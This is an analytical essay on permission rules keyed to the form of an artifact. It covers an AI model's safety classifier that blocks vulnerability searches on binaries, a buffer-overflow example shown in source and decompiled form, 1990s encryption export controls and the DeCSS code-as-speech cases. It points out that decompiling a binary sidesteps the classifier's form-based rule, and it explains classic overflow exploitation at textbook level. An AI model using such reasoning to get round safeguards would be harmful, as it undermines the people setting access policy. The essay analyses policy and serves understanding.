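# Dual-use permission rules based on artifact type rather than user intent

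## Permission rules and the forms software takes

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, will search a program for security flaws if any user gives it the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. If the user gives it the same program as a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs, a safety classifier (a separate AI system that screens the model's traffic) blocks the search. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that scanning binaries is a method "more likely to be associated with malicious actors".

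Searching for security flaws is dual-use work, useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, and anyone who controls a dual-use tool needs a way to decide which requests to allow. For this work, Anthropic uses an artifact rule, which depends on the form of the material a person submits, not on the person's intentions. Such rules are older than AI models. In the 1990s, US export officials treated encryption code printed in a book differently from the same code on a disk, and courts have had to decide when copyright law lets a company take apart a rival's compiled program. The distinctions these rules make are easiest to see by following one small program from form to form.

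### From source code to binary and back

*Buffer Overflow*, Barker's lecture slides for students at Bowdoin College, uses a five-line C function that reads a line of typed text and prints it back.

```
void echo() {
    char buf[4];  /* Way too small! */
    gets(buf);
    puts(buf);
}
```

The second line sets aside room for four characters. The routine `gets` copies whatever the user types into that space until the line ends, without checking the length, and `puts` prints the result. Hu and Hsia (2025) trace the problem to C itself in *Buffer Overflow*, slides for a University of Washington course. C does not check whether data fits the space the programmer set aside for it, and `gets` gives the programmer no way to set a limit.

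A compiler translates this text into assembly, a notation with one line for each instruction of the processor, and then into the bytes that the processor reads. Barker's compiled `echo` comes to seven instructions and 25 bytes:

| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `48 83 ec 18` | `sub $0x18,%rsp` | reserve 24 bytes of memory |
| `48 89 e7` | `mov %rsp,%rdi` | point to the start of that space |
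| `e8 a5 ff ff ff` | `callq 400680 <gets>` | read a line of input into it |
| `48 89 e7` | `mov %rsp,%rdi` | point to the start again |
| `e8 3d fe ff ff` | `callq 400520 <puts@plt>` | print the text |
| `48 83 c4 18` | `add $0x18,%rsp` | release the 24 bytes |
| `c3` | `retq` | return to the code that called `echo` |

The binary stores its instructions only as the left-hand column. Mature tools routinely and reliably convert that into the middle column, but the number four is already lost because the compiler rounded the space up to 24 bytes (`0x18` in hexadecimal), and no instruction records how much of it the programmer meant for the text. The names `gets` and `puts` come from a list of symbols stored elsewhere in the file, and software companies commonly strip most of that list before shipping a product.

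Decompilation is the attempt to get from the bytes back to something like source code. Given a stripped copy of Barker's program, Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, would produce something close to this:

```
void FUN_004006cf(void) {
    char local_18[24];
    FUN_00400680(local_18);
    puts(local_18);
    return;
}
```

`FUN_004006cf` is just the address where the function starts. `puts` keeps its name because it is in a shared system library and has to be looked up by name. Barker's program contains its own copy of `gets`, so that name is gone, and to identify it a reader would have to open `FUN_00400680` and notice that its loop never counts characters. The programmer's comment admitting the mistake is also gone.

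These losses are typical. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, lists among them variable names, function names, comments and much of the information about types, meaning what kind of data each piece of memory holds. Compilers also rearrange programs to make them faster, such as by merging one function into another, which makes the original source harder to recover. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as many-to-one, meaning that different source texts can yield the same binary. A version of `echo` with room for eight characters could well compile to the same 25 bytes, and then no tool could determine which version the programmer wrote.

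Decompiled code keeps the behaviour of the original, including its flaws. The decompiled function above still reads a line of any length into a fixed-size space. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, tested this on 287 functions with publicly disclosed flaws. They recompiled Ghidra's output and fed it inputs that had crashed the originals. Only 30% of the output compiled, but everything that did still crashed. By contrast, language models that rewrite such output into cleaner C sometimes removed the flaw by accident.

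### Vulnerabilities and exploits

The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. It may cause no harm for years. If a user types 23 characters into Barker's program, the text overflows the four-character buffer but does no harm, because the characters and the zero byte that marks the end of the text exactly fill the 24 reserved bytes. With 25 characters, the program crashes because the text overwrites part of the return address, which is stored in the next bytes of memory and is the location the processor jumps to when the function ends.

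An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability. The classic exploit for `echo` is a long line of input that contains machine instructions, padding, and a new return address that points to those instructions. When the function ends, the processor runs the attacker's code. The Morris worm of 1988 did this to a network service that read its input with `gets`. According to Hu and Hsia, it invaded about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, within hours.

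Modern systems make it harder to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. They randomize the layout of memory so an attacker cannot predict where injected code will sit, and they block instructions from running in memory meant for data. A compiler can also add code that places a secret value in front of the return address and checks that the value is intact before the function returns. Building an exploit is therefore often a separate job from finding the flaw, and a harder one. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5, a stronger model, but was far worse at turning them into exploits.

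Finding a flaw is the same work for a defender and an attacker. "This function reads input without a limit" could come from a bug report or from an attacker's notes. The defender then closes the hole by replacing `gets` with `fgets`, which takes a maximum length, while the attacker starts writing an input string to exploit it. In February 2026 an earlier Anthropic model found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Each was a possible way in for attackers until someone repaired it.

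The form of a program makes some difference to who can do what with it. Developers normally repair a program in its source code, while an attacker needs only the running program. Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) note in *VulDec* that many attack techniques target binaries. They add that defenders often have only binaries to search, because the people who depend on proprietary products, old systems and firmware (the software built into devices) often can't get the source code.

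### Four things a rule can turn on

Suppose a network engineer maintains 200 routers whose manufacturer has gone out of business. She has the firmware only as a binary. She asks an AI model to search the router's login program for flaws like the one in `echo` and to write an input that triggers each one, so she can tell real flaws from false alarms.

Under an artifact rule like Anthropic's, a user who wants to search the firmware of a device whose manufacturer has closed gets no help, because firmware is compiled code. The rule would allow the same search if the manufacturer had published the source code before it closed.

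An act rule depends on the task requested or the output produced. It might well allow the search she requested but refuse the triggering input, which is an exploit or a good part of one. The result is the same whether she sends source or binary.

Under an identity rule, permission depends on who she is and whether anybody has verified it. If her employer has been vetted, she gets both halves of what she asked for, and so does a dishonest colleague who makes the same request.

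Under the purpose rule, permission depends on what the person intends to do. The engineer gets everything because she wants to protect equipment in her care, while a burglar who types the same request gets nothing. This rule comes closest to what the rule-maker wants, and it would be the obvious choice if anyone could apply it reliably.

Real policies mix the four kinds of rule. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets every user look for vulnerabilities in "your own source code", which combines form with ownership. It also has an act rule, under which classifiers may interrupt anyone who tries to validate an exploit. Organisations that pass verification get wider access, and the company describes the programme as "built for defense", so purpose matters at the application stage.

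### Why rule-makers settle for proxies

Rule-makers cannot see a user's intent, and a burglar will claim a harmless one as readily as an engineer will. Rule-makers therefore rely on proxies, observable features that stand in for intent.

Form is an attractive proxy because it is easy to check. Every Linux executable begins with the same four bytes, which a short script can detect instantly. Verifying an organisation requires an application, documents and a reviewer, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Checking form also avoids judging anyone's character and treats every applicant alike.

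The weakness of a proxy is that it holds only on average. Anthropic's stated reason concerns the kind of people who tend to search binaries, not any danger in binaries themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers send one in a thousand of the requests to search source code and one in a hundred of the requests to search binaries. A request to search a binary is then ten times as likely to come from an attacker, but 99 of every 100 people blocked by the rule have done nothing wrong. Whether the rule is justified depends on how much damage the one attacker could do with the model's help, and on how easily the other 99 people can get their work done some other way.

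### Rules and standards

Legal scholars use "rule" in a narrower sense, to distinguish it from a "standard". A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what it prohibits. By this distinction, "no searching of binaries" is an almost pure rule, and "no malicious use" is a standard.

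*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic analysis. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who later judges what they did. This implies that if a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply each time, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). A popular AI model handles far more cases than any court, which gives its developer a strong reason to prefer rules.

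Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. The engineer knows before she writes a request that she has a binary, but she can't be sure whether a classifier will label her malicious for requesting a working exploit.

The cost comparison leaves out error. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it permits harmful conduct. The engineer's blocked request is an example of over-inclusion, or a false positive in classifier terms. Anthropic knowingly accepts some false positives. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the model's safety report in which the company acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary. Heartbleed illustrates under-inclusion. This flaw, disclosed in 2014, was in OpenSSL, a security library with public source code, and affected about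 17% of the internet by Hu and Hsia's figure. An attacker looking for a similar flaw would search source code, and an artifact rule that permits source code would allow the search.

Kaplow separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when the law gets its content, a distinction he restates in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule therefore need not be cruder than a standard, and can be as detailed as its author likes. Anthropic could, for example, allow a device's owner to search its firmware if the manufacturer no longer exists. The engineer would then get her search, but somebody would have to establish that she owns the routers and that the company is gone. Avoiding that sort of inquiry was the main reason for relying on form.

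Any artifact rule, whether it covers binaries or printed books, can be judged by whether it tracks risk and whether it resists circumvention. It tracks risk if the people on the forbidden side of the line are likelier to cause harm, or able to cause more of it, by a wide enough margin to justify the burden on everyone else. It fails to resist circumvention if people can easily change the form of the material, because they can then choose which side of the line they are on. The decompiled version of `echo` is readable C with the flaw intact. Ghidra would produce much the same result from the router firmware, whether the engineer or the burglar used it.

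## Encryption export controls and the printed book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US State Department controlled its export under the Arms Export Control Act, the same law that covered tanks and body armour. The Act provides for a Munitions List of "defense articles", and the list's entry on cryptography, quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996), covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The government feared that the spread of strong encryption abroad would leave the National Security Agency (NSA) able to read less of the foreign communications it intercepted.

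An exporter who didn't know whether a product was on the list could ask the department for a ruling. In early 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked twice within four weeks about the same source code.

### Karn's book and Karn's diskette

Karn's first request, on 12 February, concerned *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five prints source code for several encryption algorithms. The department answered on 2 March that it had no jurisdiction over the book, but said this did not apply to two diskettes that readers could order from Schneier. A week later Karn submitted a diskette containing the code from Part Five. The department ruled that the diskette was a defense article. Two appeals within the department failed, the second in June 1995, and Karn sued that September.

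The regulations exempted information in the "public domain", meaning published and generally available. The department treated the book as published information but the diskette as cryptographic software, which the list named separately. It held that the exemption covered only "technical data", not such software. The classification did not depend on who Karn was, who would receive the diskette, or what they would do with it.

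Neither the book nor the diskette could encrypt anything on its own. Karn and the government agreed that a user of the diskette would still have to write routines to get text in and out, compile the result and type a command to run it. Using the book, which Karn could export, took the same steps as using the diskette, which he couldn't, except that the reader first had to type in or scan the code.

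Karn argued that this was arbitrary, but on 22 March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled against him. The act barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the list, so Karn could raise only constitutional objections. On free speech, Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protects source code with comments. He found that the government was regulating the diskette because it would help foreigners hide their messages, not because of the ideas it expressed. A regulation of that kind stands if it serves a substantial government interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. He declined to examine whether the control did any good, because he considered that a foreign policy judgement for the president.

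To satisfy due process, the government needed only a reasonable fit between its aim and its method. Richey found one in Karn's concession that encrypting with the book took "greater effort and time" than with the diskette. Even a rule that delayed a determined foreigner by one afternoon could meet that standard. The government's lawyers also argued that if Karn only wanted foreigners to read the code, they could already read it on paper, so he must have wanted to export the disk so that they could use it. That is a fair reply to the free speech claim, but it depends on the code having already left the country.

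The diskette also carried hashing algorithms, which do not encrypt and which the regulations expressly exempted. They fell under export control only because they were on the same disk as encryption code.

While Karn's appeal was pending, the controls moved to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without overturning Richey. Commerce then reclassified the diskette, using the copy the government already had because Karn had not resubmitted it. James Lewis, who ran the responsible office, wrote to Karn that the encryption rules met constitutional requirements. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger brought separate suits that got further on whether source code is speech.

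### Six thousand pages of PGP

Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. After it spread around the world over the internet, the US government investigated him for three years for illegally exporting munitions, then dropped the case in 1996, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of an early version of PGP as a book. Its foreword warned that the book might not be exportable because the State Department had not cleared it. International distributors ignored the warning, according to *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), a notice from the University of Bremen.

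The source code of version 5.0 came out in June 1997 in twelve volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and others bought a set and brought it to Norway to scan. Optical character recognition makes mistakes, and one wrong character can stop a program from compiling, so the group needed proofreaders, who had to be outside the United States. Green (1997) asked for volunteers on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for privacy activists, explaining that each would get 100 pages and would need a computer able to process an error-correcting code for each page.

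More than 70 people from all over Europe worked for over 1,000 hours, according to the project's own count, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). They finished the last 1% at a Dutch open-air hacker festival that August, where up to about 20 people at a time spent two days working through the unscanned and broken pages. They uploaded the result at about three in the morning.

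That comes to roughly ten minutes a page, while version 5.5 took a little over one. In *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, Camphausen (1998) posted an explanation from Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who did the job with Schumacher and no other volunteers. They spent about 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January scanning the books and correcting 5,000 pages. A document feeder helped by handling some 10,000 sheets without a misfeed, but Nijssen attributed the speed mainly to the printing. The new volumes were still legally books, though their publisher had designed them for a machine to read. They used a clearer typeface, with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and came with a repair program tuned to the errors of one scanner. Nijssen suspected that someone at Zimmermann's company had tried scanning the pages before printing them.

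### Executive Order 13026 and the note on print

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved encryption, except for products designed for military use, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December.

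The Commerce Department normally did not control published software, so the administration needed a reason to treat encryption differently. Its reason, which remains in the regulations, was that the government controls encryption software "because of this functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", and not for any informational or theoretical value it may have. This responds to the free speech objection by treating the software as a device, even though it consists of text.

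The same rule added a note to section 734.3 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's export code. Under the note, a printed book "setting forth encryption source code" is not subject to the regulations, but the same source code on a diskette or CD-ROM is. This fits poorly with the theory, because code from a page and code from a disk compile to the same program with the same capacity to encrypt, although the printed code takes more work to prepare.

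The Bureau of Export Administration evidently knew that printed code could be scanned into a computer, because it reserved the option to control "scannable" printed code. The PGP volumes appeared less than six months later, and the government never used the option. Export controls on books would have been much harder to defend than controls on disks, and Judge Richey had expressly left open whether the government could restrict the export of books.

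The rule for electronic code covered websites as well as disks. Posting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it unless the site checked that each computer requesting a copy was in the United States, warned the user about the export law and obtained an acknowledgement. MIT distributed PGP 5.0 free to Americans through a page that tried to block foreign downloads. A month after the launch, the Irish Times reported that a copy was already on a server in the Netherlands.

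### Key length as a second artifact rule

For companies selling encryption software abroad, key length mattered more than whether the code was on paper or disk. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Officials can find the key length in a product's specification without asking about the buyer. A limit on key length is therefore also a rule about the artifact, but it applies to a property of the program rather than the medium that carries it.

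Since 1992 the US government had let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. The December 1996 rule kept a seven-day review for these products. It also let a company export products with 56-bit keys, the length used by the government's standard cipher, DES, until the end of 1998. In return, the company had to commit to developing or marketing "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The company had to renew this permission every six months by meeting milestones in an approved plan. Products with longer keys and no recovery feature generally needed a licence.

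Cryptographers had already advised against both lengths. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

On 28 January 1997, four weeks after the rule took effect, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 idle workstations. His network tried roughly 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, trying every 40-bit key would take 11 hours, and trying every 56-bit key would take about 82 years. But in June 1997 DESCHALL, a volunteer project that spread the search over thousands of computers on the internet, broke a 56-bit DES key after 96 days. In July 1998, five months before the 56-bit arrangement was due to end, the Electronic Frontier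 Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

Key length is a better proxy for risk than print, because a longer key makes a message harder to decrypt, while a book and a disk can hold the same program. But limiting key length only made sense if the NSA could break a short key and criminals or rival governments could not. By mid-1998, anyone with $250,000 could break a short key.

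### FREAK and Logjam

The weak ciphers remained in use after the law no longer required them. A browser and a web server start a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher that both support. Exportable software had typically paired 40-bit message keys with 512-bit keys for the initial exchange. Keys for that exchange have to be longer because attackers can use mathematical methods that are faster than trying every value. Servers supported these "export-grade" options so that foreign browsers could connect, and many administrators never switched them off.

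In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, described in *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015). The attacker sits between browser and server and alters the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sends a 512-bit key, which the browser should reject because it never asked for one, but a bug in widely used software, including Apple's Safari, made it accept. The attacker can then factor the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so factoring one key could expose many connections. Scans found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates offered export-grade keys. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

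Logjam, disclosed that May, used the same trick on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, but did not need a browser bug. Most of the computation needed to break a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends only on a large prime number, which many servers can share. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable.

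These figures count exposed servers, not actual attacks, and browser patches came quickly. But the limits were still weakening connections about 15 years after the government lifted them for most foreign customers, and many of the people exposed were Americans using American websites.

### How the rules loosened

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, relaxed most of the controls. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review, though sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence. Source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty needed no review, and the exporter only had to send the bureau a copy or a web address by the time of export. Exporters who posted such code for anyone to download no longer had to screen visitors, and posting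 it did not count as knowingly exporting to an embargoed country.

On 19 October, the Bureau of Export Administration's second *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) extended the treatment of public source code to binaries compiled from it, if they were free of charge. Binaries that cost money fell under a separate exception with its own conditions.

In 1996, the one-time review of mass-market software released only binaries. A company that wanted to export its source code had to make a separate case, probably because a foreign programmer with the source of a 40-bit product could easily lengthen the key. By 2000 the government had reversed this preference and was relaxing the rules for source code first, partly to accommodate open-source development.

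The later steps were smaller. In 2002 the agency, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, let exporters send mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review. The Bureau's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software and Other Specified Publicly Available Encryption* (2011) removed binaries compiled from public source code from the regulations but left the source code in, so for the next five years an open-source program's source code was more regulated than the compiled program. Public source code was also removed in 2016, provided its publisher had sent the notification.

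The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) also reduced the notification requirements. Publishers of source code now have to email the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", according to a law firm's alert, *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*. The term generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

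| Form of the same encryption code | December 1996 | End of 2000 | 2011 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in a book | Outside the regulations | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Source code online for anyone to download | Licence needed, except for Canada | Exportable after one notification | Exportable after notification | Outside, with an email required for non-standard cryptography |
| Free binary compiled from that source | Licence needed, or a one-time review for mass-market products | Exportable on the same terms as the source | Outside | Outside |

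Section 742.15(b), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, now governs public encryption source code. Such code "is not subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) as long as the publisher meets the notification requirement for non-standard cryptography. Code counts as public even if its author charges a royalty on commercial products built with it, although in 2000 the royalty would have put it in a different category. If the cryptographic functions of non-standard code change, the publisher must send a new copy unless the original notification gave a web address that is still correct.

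Official guidance has lagged behind the regulation. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still stated that public source code is no longer subject to the regulations "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", with no exception for standard cryptography. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, written for open-source developers, follows the regulation.

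The Bureau of Industry and Security's section 734.3 also still contains the note on print, which exempts "a printed book or other printed material" and names diskettes and CD-ROMs as examples of what is controlled. The note now matters very little for published code, which is outside the regulations in either form, but it could still matter for code a company keeps to itself. Under *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, sending such code abroad electronically is an export, while mailing a printout is not, on a literal reading of the note.

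Export controls still use key length to classify encryption products. A flowchart from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2017) sets 56 bits as the threshold above which a product may be controlled. Almost all modern encryption exceeds that threshold, but most of it can be exported under a standing exception.

Today's rules therefore depend mainly on whether the code is publicly available, and printing or compiling it does not change the answer.

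### Did friction slow the spread?

The government's best defence is that a control can work even if some people get around it. Few people will scan 6,000 pages. An intelligence agency cares more about what most of its targets use by default than about what a determined expert can build, and every obstacle leaves more of those targets using weak encryption or none. Richey thought Karn could not seriously dispute that, without the restriction, more cryptographic products would be available to foreign intelligence sources.

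The distinction between print and disk did little to restrict access to PGP. PGP 5.0 took about two months to get from the printed page to a European website, and scanning and correcting version 5.5 took less than two weeks. Those delays affected only people who wanted a legal copy. Anyone willing to ignore US law could use the copy on the Dutch server, and a foreign intelligence target had no reason to obey that law. The scanning and correcting also had to be done only once, by seventy people, and after that a user in Oslo or Tehran could download the result. Richey's comparison of one person with the book and one person with the diskette did not account for this.

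The defence is stronger for commercial software. Financial Cryptography reprints a passage in which Sameer Parekh, whose company C2Net moved its development offshore to avoid the controls, recalled that most other companies "opted to sell broken products to their overseas customers". So for much of the 1990s the ordinary browser outside North America had weak encryption, as the government wanted. But this was the result of limits on key length and the licensing of commercial products, which would have worked just as well if Karn had been free to mail his diskette.

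Foreign suppliers also offered strong encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The count doesn't measure how many people used these products, and many may have sold badly, but it shows that a foreign buyer could find strong encryption without scanning a printed book.

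How much intelligence the controls preserved is not public. Executive Order 13026 kept them in place "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and barred courts from reviewing foreign availability because the evidence was classified. The NSA may have read valuable traffic for years because exported software was weak. That would support the key-length limits, but it would do little to justify treating code on paper differently from code on disk. When the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted controls on publicly available binaries in 2011, it reasoned that doing so would have "no effect on export control policy" because anyone could already download them. Karn had made much the same argument about his diskette in 1995, when the code was already in bookshops and on the internet.

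## When a description counts as a working tool

Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code is speech. Two appeals courts decided the question in challenges to the same export rules by professors Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, and a third court took it up in a case about copying DVDs. All three held that code can be speech, but they had more trouble deciding what follows when the same text can also operate a machine.

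### Three versions of Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can reverse. According to Judge Betty Fletcher in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), he thought this distinction absurd and designed Snuffle, a method for turning a hash function into an encryption system.

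Bernstein described his encryption method, Snuffle, in a paper with equations, in C source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions that put the code into prose almost word for word. The State Department first said he needed a licence to export any of them. In June 1995, after he sued, it released the paper but continued to restrict the code and the instructions. Officials treated the two English texts differently, apparently because the instructions told the reader how to program a computer and the paper only explained the idea. Yet the source code could not encrypt anything even when compiled, because Bernstein had left out the hash function.

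In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Fletcher's first premise was that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer can't use it until a compiler has translated it. Her second, which rested on evidence, was that cryptographers do publish their ideas as source code, since it is more exact than English and colleagues can compile and test it. If so, requiring a licence to publish source code is a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts accept those only with tight safeguards, including a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. The export rules set a 90-day limit that stopped applying once an application went to the president, and they allowed no judicial review.

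Judge Thomas Nelson, in dissent, made the obvious objection to the first premise, which is that compiling takes only a few keystrokes. He called source code a building tool and argued that most people who receive encryption code want to keep their messages secret, not to discuss cryptography. He also took the exemption for printed books as evidence that the government wanted to control the tool and not the ideas. Fletcher answered that under the government's theory, even "one drop" of functionality would remove all protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could hardly entitle the government to license speech.

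Nelson was probably right about the typical person downloading PGP, and Fletcher was right about Snuffle. Her ruling was narrow, since she did not hold that all software is expressive and expressed no opinion on object code. The ruling also never became binding law. An order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and a law review article by Post (2000) reports that the court dismissed the appeal in April and sent the case back.

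### Junger's web page and Kerr's padlock

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him four of his five programs were controlled. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy that contained controlled software.

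The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, ruled on his case in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians exchange music through scores that most people can't read. Martin needed only that possibility, whereas Fletcher had relied on evidence of how cryptographers use code.

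Martin left the question of function to a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. At that stage the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule "will in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way". Richey had declined to ask this about Karn's diskette. The distinction between print and disk might well have failed the test, but Martin never applied it. The regulations had changed since the argument, so he sent the case back to the trial court.

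Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that Martin's reasoning would make all code speech, because all code conveys information about itself. Handing someone a padlock is also a good way to show how a padlock works, but nobody thinks a padlock is speech. The Second Circuit replied the following year that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can read. That distinguishes the two, but the court also accepted that most programs would probably qualify as speech, which concedes Kerr's larger point.

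### DeCSS and the skeleton key

Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System, or CSS, so that only licensed players could show them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player, extracted its keys and wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption. He seems to have wanted a DVD player for Linux, which had no licensed one. He posted only the executable. Two months later Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted both the executable and the source code on the magazine's website, at the end of an article about DeCSS.

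Eight film studios sued Eric Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans trafficking in technology designed primarily to get around copy protection. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred him from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, or knowingly linking to it.

The judges were more generous than Fletcher about what counts as speech. They reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that experienced programmers can read object code, so the difference between source and object code did not matter. But code can also make a computer do something, and they held that the Act applied to DeCSS only because of that capacity. A ban on keys that open jail cells would not become censorship because some of the keys had slogans on them. Because the restriction did not depend on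 what the code told human readers, it had to meet only the intermediate standard Martin had described, and the court found that it did. Nobody had proposed a way to stop the tool from spreading instantly worldwide while leaving the readable text alone.

Corley's side objected to the comparison with a key. A key works whether or not it has a slogan on it, but a program's readable text is also the part that works. On this view, banning a text because it tells a computer how to decrypt CSS means banning it for what it says. The skeleton key comparison doesn't really answer that objection, and the court ultimately relied on a claim about speed.

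That claim came up in reply to another objection, that code is as passive as a cake recipe until a person decides to run it. The court accepted that somebody has to act but thought the act trivial, because a user of DeCSS only has to click once, while a cook has to understand a recipe, decide to follow it and do the work. The court quoted at length from the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, who had answered a commentator's criticism that functionality is merely "a proxy for effects or harm". Kaplan agreed that it was a proxy but defended it as a good one. Once a program that defeats a security measure is on the internet, he wrote, the only rational assumption is that somebody will use it, and every recipient can pass on perfect copies.

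Kaplan was confident about this, but he had only indirect evidence that DeCSS increased piracy, such as a rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs. Hundreds of websites had carried the program by the time the studios sued, and he acknowledged that it was still widely available when he issued his order. He was probably right that people would use DeCSS, but it is less clear that removing one copy from one website prevented much of that use.

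Kaplan applied an artifact rule to the DeCSS program but something close to a purpose rule to links to it, because he feared that a stricter rule would deter people from linking at all. A website owner was liable for a link only if the owner knew the program was on the other site, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and made or kept the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit affirmed the order without deciding whether the Constitution required so demanding a test.

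### Touretzky's gallery

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the defence and built a website called the *Gallery of CSS Descramblers*. He asked where a program ends and a description of the same algorithm begins, if the law can suppress the first but not the second. He collected versions of the algorithm that each differ only slightly from their neighbours, including C source code, a picture of source code, a version in a programming language he had invented, and a plain English version of the code. Other people sent in more, including a poem of over 450 haiku by the programmer Seth Schoen.

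| Form of the algorithm | What must happen before it decrypts a disc |
|---|---|
| The executable Johansen posted | Someone runs it |
| C source code | Someone compiles it |
| A picture of the source code, or a T-shirt with the code on it | Someone retypes or scans it, then compiles it |
| A program in a language with no compiler | Someone writes a compiler, or translates the program by hand |
| A line-by-line account in English | A programmer writes the code it describes |
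| Haiku | The same, with more patience |

A rule could draw the line between the first two rows, banning the compiled program but allowing the source code. People could still study the source, but the ban would hardly inconvenience anyone who wanted to copy a film, because compilers are free and take seconds to run. If the line were drawn just above the invented language instead, a page of code in that language would be lawful until somebody wrote a compiler for it. It would then become an unlawful tool, even though its text had not changed.

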